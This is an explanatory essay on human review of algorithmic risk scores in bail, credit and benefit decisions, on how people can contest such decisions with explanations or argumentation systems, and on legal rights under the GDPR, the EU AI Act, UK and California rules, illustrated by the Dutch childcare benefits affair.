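In Kentucky, where judges could depart from the system's recommendations, Albright found that the lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two causes from an earlier version of the study. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants. In Virginia, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants in the courts that responded most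 to the tool, partly because judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

### How often overrides improve decisions

For a yes-or-no decision, an override either corrects an error or creates one, so overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. This is hard to achieve when the machine is rarely wrong. If a caseworker overrode 80 of the 800 clear benefit claims at random, she would correct about 4 errors and create about 76. The office's accuracy would fall from 87% to about 80%.

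The best field evidence on how reviewers use scores comes from bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a released defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. The judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those whom it recommended releasing.

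A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if she is good at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those defendants had actually been jailed, so the researchers faced the selective labels problem.

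To estimate the missing outcomes, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's roughly random assignment of judges to similar cases. In an invented example, three judges release 80%, 90% and 95% of defendants below a certain score, and 14%, 15% and 15.5% of those released commit misconduct. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 16% for the whole group.

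The people judges released had an average misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's decisions would have produced. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on its variables. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that the worse judges also released fewer unrelated defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while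 on pretrial release, but the better judges did not.

### The argument for removing discretion

These results support taking some decisions away from people. If a judge is harsher this week because of an unrelated case, her discretion only adds inconsistency. Stevenson and Doleac cite a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) in which using an algorithm to make pretrial detention decisions could have reduced crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population.

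One reply is that such comparisons depend on how researchers fill in the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. When Angelova and colleagues made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about those outcomes and ignored the random assignment of judges, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Their estimate of 90% is much more informative, but it relies on extrapolating correctly.

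Another reply is that the label may omit some of the decision maker's legitimate aims. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may have mistaken leniency towards young people for poor prediction. This objection is weaker for the bail study, because the law gave judges a single aim and the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. It is stronger for the couple rule, because a caseworker who considers what Parliament meant the rule to do is interpreting the law, even if her decisions match fewer of the old labels.

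The simulation also assumes that courts would follow the algorithm. In Virginia, judges often didn't, and the expected fall in reoffending didn't appear. An agency that introduces a tool but leaves the final decision to people has to measure how those people use it.

### Conditions that affect reviewers

The evidence on working conditions is still limited. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that rated its evidence as weak overall because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the other research uses artificial tasks or is mainly conceptual. The field studies nevertheless suggest several conditions that an office should examine.

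The time reviewers have probably affects how they use a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on automated advice. In the bail study, hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges had usually decided beforehand from a written report. But the admissions officers also had heavy workloads, and the choice of score made no detectable difference to their decisions. More time may help mainly when reviewers can use it to find new information.

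Reviewers therefore also need information the model lacks, such as what the Allegheny workers learned from the calls. Lee and colleagues describe a trial at Georgia State University in which about two-thirds of student advisers' interventions plausibly drew on such information. But more information doesn't guarantee better decisions. The worse bail judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. For the couple rule, an interview would help most if the caseworker knew which facts were legally relevant.

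Feedback could teach a reviewer which of her overrides were right, but it is often one-sided. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have. The benefits office could have the same problem if an audit finds wrongful payments but wrongful cuts come to light only on appeal. Caseworkers would then learn to cut doubtful claims. Reviewing a random sample of both payments and cuts would give them more balanced feedback.

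The consequences of disagreeing with a score also affect how reviewers use their authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding a score should not hurt a reviewer's career, even where managers measure how many cases staff complete. If reviewers have to explain only their overrides, accepting the score is easier. The office could instead require a short reason for every decision, which would also give the claimant something to contest.

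Outside pressure doesn't reliably improve decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. But *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct rates changed little. These judges may have been protecting themselves from blame, as Albright suggests Kentucky's judges did.

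The office can also change the point at which the caseworker sees the score. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites research showing that people over-rely on AI less often when they must decide before seeing its recommendation, although they like this arrangement less. A caseworker could record a provisional decision and a reason, then see the score and revise her decision if necessary. This would take longer, but it would show how often the score changed her mind, which the RisCanvi agreement rate cannot show.

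### Human oversight as a safeguard

Many governments allow algorithms in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees them, and some laws require this oversight. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents on such oversight. He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. The policies can make matters worse by making a poor system appear safeguarded and shifting blame from the agency and the vendor to the official who approved the result.

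The Allegheny study shows that experienced workers can catch some errors, so Green's point about reliability doesn't mean that people never can. Lee and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for human oversight in general. Officers who weren't swayed by which of two scores they saw may still have missed faults that both models shared.

Green's concern about legitimacy applies even when reviewers are good. A caseworker who overrides the carer's cut helps one household, but the classifier still gives the next carer a score of 0.95. If a colleague approves the next carer's cut, the office can say a person made the decision, and the colleague can say she followed the system. Lee and colleagues also cite Brayne and Christin's fieldwork in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible and accountable parts of the organisation.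 Claimants would find decisions made there harder to challenge.

Green would still allow agencies to combine algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The agency could not use the system until the public had reviewed these justifications and a democratic process had approved them. If an algorithm violated fundamental rights or didn't suit the decision, human oversight would not make it acceptable.

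The benefits office could gather some of this evidence by giving caseworkers closed claims, some with correct drafts and some with deliberately wrong ones. It could count how many wrong drafts they caught and how many correct ones they changed, then compare the results with those of caseworkers who saw only the score or nothing. For claims that depend on a disputed reading of "couple", the office would need lawyers to assess the caseworkers' reasons.

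## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

Caseworkers will miss some wrong drafts, and the claimant then has to challenge the result herself. She needs evidence that the office made a mistake to do this, and most automated explanations don't provide it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) points out that researchers have paid far less attention to contesting a decision than to recourse, which is advice on what a person can change to get a better decision next time.

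### Contesting and recourse

Recourse treats the present decision as correct. A lender might tell a refused applicant that it will approve her once she pays off her credit card. If she does, both her score and her actual chance of repaying the loan should improve. An applicant who contests the refusal says that the lender misjudged her, because she would have repaid the loan without any change in her finances.

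The difference matters to the woman who looks after her disabled cousin. The office might find, using its model, that closing the joint account would restore her payment. But she needs the account to manage her cousin's money, and she objects that the office should never have counted it against her.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that recourse assumes cooperation, whereas contesting a decision is adversarial because the institution may not want its mistake found. Recourse also has to identify something the person can change, but evidence of discrimination usually concerns something she can't, such as her race or age. For a decision to count as contestable, Huang and Grote require only evidence strong enough to trigger a review, not evidence strong enough to overturn the decision.

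*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) uses a broader definition. It describes systems that stay open to human intervention throughout their lifecycle, with built-in safeguards, interactive controls, explanations, a way to request intervention and tools for outside scrutiny. An earlier version calls this a procedural relationship between the people subject to decisions and those who control the system. Under this definition, claimants' advisers could dispute the choice of labels before the office cut anyone's payment. The narrower definition excludes such disputes, but makes it easier to ask whether a particular piece of information justifies reversing a particular decision. Evidence on what people subject to decisions want is scarce, according to *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues), which studied the question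 using a scenario about detecting illegal holiday rentals.

### Two standards of correctness

Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the decision maker's own aims. A lender wants to approve the people who will repay, so a decision is normatively correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who wouldn't. The lender can't see the future. It can only consider the chance of repayment given the facts it uses, p(x), and set a threshold τ for the risk it accepts. A decision is epistemically correct, meaning correct given that information, if it approves exactly when p(x) > τ. In practice the lender approves when

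p̂(x̃) > τ

where p̂ is its model's estimate and x̃ is the data in its files. Either can be wrong.

Suppose a lender's approval threshold is 0.6 and an applicant's true chance of repayment, given her circumstances, is 0.7. If the model estimates it at 0.5, the refusal is epistemically wrong, but it may still be normatively correct because she could be among the 30% of similar applicants who default. Conversely, a lender can correctly estimate someone's chance at 0.5 and refuse her although she would have repaid.

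Freiesleben and colleagues set aside objections to the decision maker's aims, so their account is of limited use for the couple rule. Time would show whether a loan is repaid, but whether the carer and her cousin "live as a couple" depends partly on how one reads the statute. If the office defines the right answer as whatever past caseworkers would have said, its decision can be correct by both standards and still be wrong in law. The carer then has to argue that the office is predicting the wrong thing, which the statute entitles her to do.

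### What explanations can show

Freiesleben and colleagues examined three common methods of explaining a model's answer. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in a person's data that would have changed the decision. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's scores for similar cases, and the weights indicate whether each variable raises or lowers those scores. An anchor is a condition under which the model gives nearly all similar cases the same answer.

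People can compare these explanations with common sense. For example, they expect similar applicants to get similar answers, and they don't expect a larger loan request to improve their chances. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when an explanation conflicts with common sense, the conflict can reveal an error near the person's case, though not necessarily in it, provided that common sense is right and some technical conditions hold.

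One example comes from a public dataset of 1,000 German loans. A decision tree, which is a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, also gave the loan amount a positive weight. This inconsistency doesn't show that the lender should have approved the smaller loan, because the tree may have been right about 1,344 and wrong about 1,382. The tree was a poor model in any case, since it classified 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

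An artificial example from the same paper shows why LIME's evidence is weaker still. A single variable x runs from 0 to 1, and the true chance of repayment equals x. The model's score is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. The thresholds for the score and the true chance are both 0.5. At x = 0.6, LIME correctly shows that the score falls as x rises, although the true chance goes up. The score there is 0.8 and the true chance is 0.6, so approval is correct, as it is for everyone within 0.1 of this applicant. The conflict between the two trends proves that some scores are wrong, but it doesn't prove that any nearby decision is wrong.

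Anchors have a different problem in that they may add nothing to a person's argument against a decision. Suppose an anchor shows that the model refuses nearly everyone who has a certain type of bank account and wants a loan of more than 31 months. An applicant replies that her large savings are sufficient reason to approve her. If she is right, the refusal was wrong in her case, which is a stronger conclusion than Freiesleben and colleagues' theorem establishes. But that conclusion follows from her argument about savings, which she could have made without the anchor.

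Huang and Grote tested counterfactuals against several ways a decision can go wrong. In the real case of Kyle Behm, a lawsuit alleged that employers used personality tests that screened out people with certain mental health conditions. A counterfactual showing that a higher test score would have got Behm an interview was useful to him because he had bipolar disorder and had reports from earlier jobs showing that it had not affected his work. The same explanation might be useless to a candidate without such reports.

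Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics. An applicant might still be refused if only her race or only her sex were different, but get an interview if both were. Checking every combination of five characteristics, with one alternative for each, takes 31 counterfactuals. An employer that chooses which to disclose can leave out the damaging ones.

Some errors come from outdated records or unusual cases and have little to do with how the model weighs the facts. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her debts is out of date. A counterfactual about her debts might alert her to the mistake, but one about her savings would not, so the bank would do better to show her the record. In another example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient, Yaojun, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets often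 contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the usual link between diet and fatigue doesn't apply to him. A counterfactual about his diet could help him explain this, but only if he already knows how thalassemia affects iron levels.

### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three grounds for reversing a decision: equally good models make different predictions about the person, the data about her are wrong, or the decision left out decisive evidence.

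For the first, they consider models that come from the same selection process and differ only in choices such as the random seed. Suppose a lender trains 100 of these models, and 70 reject an applicant while 30 approve her. If rejection is epistemically correct, 30 models are wrong. If approval is correct, 70 are wrong. A model drawn at random therefore errs with probability at least 0.3. In general,

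P(error) ≥ min(share that approve, share that reject)

This assumes that the applicant's data are accurate and that the lender has no good reason to think its own model is better than the others. The smaller share in a finite sample of models also tends to understate the bound. For example, if the population of models splits evenly, the minority in a sample of ten averages about 38%.

The bound doesn't show which side is wrong, so it is of limited use against a decision the lender has already made. The figure of 0.3 applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows its answer. Once the lender has refused the applicant, its model is one of the 70 that refused her, and those 70 are either all right or all wrong about her. To find the chance that they are wrong, she would need to know how often approval is correct when models split this way.

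How strongly a 70–30 split among 100 models supports rejection depends on how the models' errors are related. If the models erred independently and each was right 60% of the time, the split would favour rejection by about 11 million to one, starting from even odds. Real models share many errors, so the split is far weaker evidence than that, though shared errors don't make the minority right.

The bound also can't exceed 0.5, because the smaller of two shares is never more than half. Disagreement alone therefore can't prove that a refusal was more likely wrong than right. A 70–30 split seems enough to trigger a review under Huang and Grote's lower standard, but not to overturn the decision. A lender could still approve every applicant whom at least 30% of its models would approve, but it would need to justify that policy by the harm of wrongful refusals, since the theorem doesn't justify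 it.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling people how the models split in their case, and sampling the models at random without looking at the person's data. Otherwise a lender could pick models that agree with its decision. Even a random sample won't help the carer if every model gives her about 0.95.

### Wrong data and missing evidence

Wrong data give a person a stronger argument. Suppose a claimant's file lists a joint account that she closed before she applied. The error raises her score from 0.41 to 0.62, and the office cuts her payment. Freiesleben and colleagues' proof that such a decision is contestable assumes that the model is right, which the claimant can't verify. But the office assumes the same whenever it uses the model, so it can't easily reject that assumption when the result favours her.

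A person has to see her data to find mistakes in it, such as outdated entries or records that belong to someone with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend giving people their data and "what-if" access, which lets them enter alternative values and see the resulting score. A wrong entry that doesn't affect the result would still need correcting, but it would not justify reversing the decision.

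Sometimes every entry is accurate but something important is missing. A professor who suspects a student of cheating can look at the student's handwritten notes and the essay's version history, while a detection program may consider only the final text. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decision makers should take such evidence into account because beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They prove that additional facts do not increase the average number of normative errors made by a decision maker who uses the evidence perfectly.

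For the number of errors, this holds in general only when the threshold is 0.5. Suppose a lender with a threshold of 0.6 approves 1,000 people who each have a 62% chance of repaying, and 380 of them default. New evidence splits them into 500 people at 59% and 500 at 65%. The lender now refuses the 59% group, including 295 people who would have repaid, and 175 people in the other group default. Errors rise from 380 to 470. The lender still benefits, because it chose a threshold above 0.5 to reflect that a default is worse for it than a lost customer. If it gains 0.4 from each repaid loan and loses 0.6 from each default, its total gain rises from 20 to 25. Extra evidence therefore improves decisions by the lender's weighting of errors, but it may not make them more accurate.

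The lender also has no model that covers every new fact an applicant might offer, so the applicant has to explain why a fact matters and a person has to judge her explanation. Reviewers may judge badly, like the bail judges who gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses.

This ground could help the carer if the file didn't mention her cousin's disability, because caseworkers who knew about it might agree that the two are not a couple. If those caseworkers would still consider them a couple, she has to challenge their reading of the rule instead.

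### Questions chosen by the person affected

Huang and Grote propose giving people a limited number of queries and letting them choose the questions. Behm could have asked what would have happened with a higher personality score, and then with a different race. The employer could no longer decide which counterfactuals he saw. People also know their own circumstances, so they can ask about things that an automatic search would miss.

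A claimant may not know which of her circumstances matter. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient whose doctor asks what might have caused her headaches. The patient knows how she lives but not which habits are relevant. They suggest having case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge help people choose their questions. The claimant could test her most plausible suspicion first, or ask about different topics in case that suspicion is wrong. This help costs money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much an institution should have to spend.

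Queries can also expose the model. If the model uses a standard formula to turn a weighted sum into a score, each exact score gives one linear equation in the weights. With 20 variables and a constant, 21 well-chosen queries can reveal the whole model. A limit of five queries per person wouldn't prevent this, because five people could pool their results. The office could round the scores or return only a yes or no, which would slow reconstruction but also give each claimant less information. Some attacks can also extract sensitive information about other people. A lender may want to protect a trade secret as well, but a benefits office has a weaker case for secrecy because it applies a public statute.

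People might also use what they learn to game the system. A couple who discover that a joint account raises their score could close it and share their money in cash. Their household would be the same, but the model would now misclassify it. Huang and Grote warn that better-off people find such changes easier, so gaming can increase inequality. The risk is smaller in the contest itself, because it concerns the facts on the date of the decision, which nobody can change afterwards. But an applicant can use the answers she gets in her next application. Recourse advice carries the same risk, since it tells people directly what to change.

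### Systems designed for argument

Querying a model shows how its output changes with different facts, but doesn't enable it to address an objection. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that a contestable system needs explanations, grounds from the challenger, a way for the two sides to interact, and redress when a challenge succeeds.

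In one example, a lender gives loans only to people with continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave can object to the refusal or to the step that treated her leave as an interruption. A regulator can object to the whole rule without referring to any applicant. If the objection succeeds, the lender can add an exception for parental leave, which also helps later applicants. An exception for carers would work the same way in the benefits office.

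Leofante and colleagues recommend computational argumentation, which represents reasons as items that support or attack one another and uses a formula to work out which conclusion prevails. Algocate, by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, is an earlier system of this kind. Freiesleben and colleagues describe it as interactively generating evidence for and against a decision by referring to norms, but they object that it needs a complete logical statement of those norms and a ranking of arguments by strength. For the couple rule, someone would have to decide in advance whether "she is his carer" outweighs "they share an account", which is the question the carer wants to argue about.

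Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, have a language model write the arguments and assign each a weight from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then calculates the result. Several arguments on the same side, with strengths v₁ to vₙ, combine into

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

If b is the starting weight of a claim, s the combined strength of its supporters and a that of its attackers, the claim's final strength is

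b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is larger, or b − b(a − s) if a is larger.

The system accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5. The same formula gives the strength of an argument that other arguments support or attack.

The claim that the carer and her cousin are a couple starts at a neutral 0.5. A supporting argument, that they share a home and an account, has a weight of 0.8. An attacking argument, that they are relatives, has a weight of 0.6. The claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, so the office cuts her payment.

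She replies that the shared account is not evidence of romance, because she opened it to manage money for her cousin, who cannot manage it himself. A reviewer accepts this reply and gives it a weight of 0.9. The reply attacks the supporting argument, whose strength falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. The attacking argument is now stronger than the supporting one by 0.52, so the strength of the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.24. The system no longer classifies them as a couple, and anyone can see which argument changed the result.

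In an example from Freedman and colleagues, lowering the weight of one fallacious argument from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected a wrong answer. They also prove that adding or strengthening an argument never moves the result in the wrong direction, though it may not move the result at all. If one attacking argument already has a strength of 1, further attacks on the same claim have no effect.

Whoever sets the numbers still has a lot of power. The carer's reply changes the result only if the reviewer gives it a weight of at least 0.25. Repeating an argument also increases its effect, because the formula counts each version separately. Three versions of one argument, each with a strength of 0.5, have a combined strength of 0.875, so someone would have to remove the duplicates.

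Freedman and colleagues tested seven language models on general-knowledge, reasoning and medical claims, with 500 claims of each type, half of them true. The table shows the seven models' average accuracy. The argument-based versions used one supporting and one attacking argument per claim.

| Method | General knowledge | Reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 72% | 66% | 60% |
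| Have it reason step by step first | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| Arguments, starting from a neutral 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Arguments, starting from the model's own estimate | 74% | 66% | 58% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as ordinary prompting. This is roughly true of the version that starts from the model's own estimate, though it did slightly worse on medical claims. The version with a neutral start, whose result depends only on the arguments, was five to seven percentage points less accurate than asking directly. A larger model, GPT-4o, showed a similar pattern on the medical claims, with an accuracy of 85% when asked directly, 74% with the neutral start and 83% when starting from its own estimate. These models are all old now, so newer ones may do better.

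The more accurate version is also harder to contest, because nobody has given a reason for the starting estimate. If the model had started the carer's claim at 0.95, the reviewer would have had to give her reply a weight of at least 0.84 to change the result. A reviewer could lower the starting estimate directly, but would have no stated argument to assess.

These tests measured the systems' answers before anyone had objected to them, so they don't show whether real people's objections would make decisions more accurate. Because the tests used claims with known answers, they also don't show how the method would handle a disputed legal term. Freedman and colleagues suggest that experts could add their own arguments in legal or medical cases. In the benefits office, claimants and their advisers would need to add theirs too, since a language model may never produce the carer's reply.

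## Legal rights to contest and how appeals work

The carer's reply can restore her payment only if someone must consider it and has the power to act on it. She will probably never reach a judge. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes over algorithmic decisions to end in negotiation with the decision maker, so she needs rights she can cite in a letter as well as in court.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

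The best-known legal right to contest an automated decision is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly serious way. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

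A benefits office would normally rely on a law that authorises its decisions. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them, so the carer may have to look for her right to contest the decision in her country's benefits legislation.

The right to contest a decision can depend on whether it was "solely" automated. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which four Uber drivers lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

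A caseworker who approves the office's drafts unread would probably fail this test. One who interviews claimants and weighs the score with the rest of the file would pass, and her claimants would fall outside Article 22 because a person made the decision. This is reasonable if she listened to them, but it means that claimants lose the right to contest under Article 22 once a human takes a real part in the decision, even if that human misreads the rule.

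### When a score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice considered a loan decision involving two companies. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

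The Court ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would lack legal protection, because SCHUFA could say it decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

Proving that a lender draws strongly on a score is harder. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, but, as with the Catalan prison tool, a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that people relied on the score. A court would learn more from the lender's instructions to its staff, or from how staff handled wrong scores. The ruling also leaves the applicant dealing with two institutions, because a reviewer at SCHUFA can correct the score but can't grant the loan.

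### What the decision maker must explain

A person who wants to contest a decision also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this means in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form she can understand. Sending her the formula is not enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

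The carer would learn from a counterfactual about the joint account that the account counted against her, but not why the office treats a carer's access to money as evidence of living as a couple. Freiesleben and colleagues consider three kinds of evidence strong enough to reverse a decision, and argue that people already have some legal rights to them. Evidence of wrong data is the easiest to obtain, since the GDPR lets people see their data and have errors corrected.

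### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. At present, a company that claims automation is necessary for a contract can face the objection that a human could have decided just as effectively. Turki explains that this objection would no longer be enough on its own. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, warns that a company could then justify automation simply by building its business around it.

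National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first resisted the change. *Datenschutz-Reform* reports that a Council draft from February 2026 removed it. By April a milder version had returned. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions, but adds an explanatory recital saying that automation can be necessary for a contract even if it isn't the only way to make the decision. The Council's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026) keeps this clarification and says that a company choosing between equally effective automated systems should use the less intrusive one.

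The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the Council's GDPR changes and doesn't mention Article 22. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations will start once the European Parliament has its own position. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

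The change would have little effect on a benefits office, which relies on legislation rather than a contract. It would matter more to Uber, which could argue that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. Drivers could still ask for a human to intervene afterwards, but it would be harder to argue that a human should have made the original decision.

Another part of the package could make evidence harder to get. Six Uber drivers used their right of access to find out how Uber's systems affected their work, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the company to disclose specified data and information about some automated decisions. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed amendments to four past workplace cases. According to Turki, they concluded that an employer could resist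 an access request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute rather than to protect her data.

The Council's May draft is narrower. It requires the organisation to show that the person has an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation. But its examples also include requests meant "to adversely affect a judicial procedure" or to burden public authorities. An office might try to apply these examples to a claimant who asks for her whole file while preparing an appeal.

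### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies even when a person makes the final decision, so it covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. Systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk, as do many systems for credit scoring and recruitment. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, guard against automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

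Article 86 lets a person ask for a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision that seriously affects her and of the system's role in it. The carer might learn that a score of 0.95 led the caseworker to treat her as part of a couple. But neither article gives her a right to appeal, so she would have to appeal under benefits law and use the explanation there.

She will also have to wait. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Council adopted a separate set of amendments on 29 June 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including benefits and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

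Article 14 is among the postponed duties. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to have applied since August 2026, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system in the postponed chapter. An office that received a request in December 2026 could therefore argue that it did not yet owe an explanation.

### Britain and California

Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new articles, in force since February 2026, that allow most significant automated decisions with safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

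A British claimant has a stronger right outside data protection law. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for the computer. The claimant can ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal. The tribunal can hear her, interpret the statute for itself and substitute its own decision, whatever score the department used. If she argued that the couple rule was never meant for carers, the tribunal would have to address that argument.

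Rules from California's privacy regulator cover private companies' automated decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. The rules took effect in January 2026, but companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. A company that uses a system in place of human judgment must generally let people opt out. It need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who understands the system's output, considers the information they provide and can overturn the decision. For some hiring and admission decisions, a company need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if its system works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

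| Rule | What triggers it | Who reviews | Can the reviewer depart from the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A person acting for the organisation | Yes, or the review would not count as human intervention |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | Use of a high-risk system, even if a human decides | Staff who oversee the system, but there is no separate appeal | Yes, the design must allow it |
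| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A person acting for the organisation | Yes, if the intervention is to be meaningful |
| California rules | A significant decision by a private company without human involvement | A qualified person at the company, if it offers an appeal | Yes, the rules require this authority |

All four rules leave the first review to the organisation that made the decision. They give the reviewer authority over the model's output, but the organisation may still require her to follow its own interpretation of the law. A regulator or court can intervene later, although many people will have given up by then.

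### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, tens of thousands of families suffered because both officials and judges interpreted the rules harshly. The tax authority's benefits department paid parents an advance towards childcare and could reclaim it if they turned out to be ineligible. From 2013 it used a model to decide which claims to check. The model learned from past claims that officials had marked correct or incorrect, and gave each new claim a risk score from 0 to 1. Officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores.

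Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the official received no information about why a claim had a high risk score and had to look for the reason herself. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

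The model's score did not by itself establish that a family owed money. Many of the worst cases began with group investigations of childminding agencies, which officials had started on their own suspicions. The debts grew so large because officials applied the law by reclaiming the entire benefit if a parent could not prove that she had paid all of her own contribution. For example, a hypothetical mother who received €9,000 but lacked receipts for €400 of her own share would owe the full €9,000.

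Parents who objected often did not know what they had done wrong. The department asked for documents without explaining what was missing, and some parents later received files with most of the text blacked out. Those who went to court were hindered by the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, which for years accepted that the statute required full repayment. In October 2019 it changed its interpretation and held that the same statute allowed the department to take account of individual circumstances.

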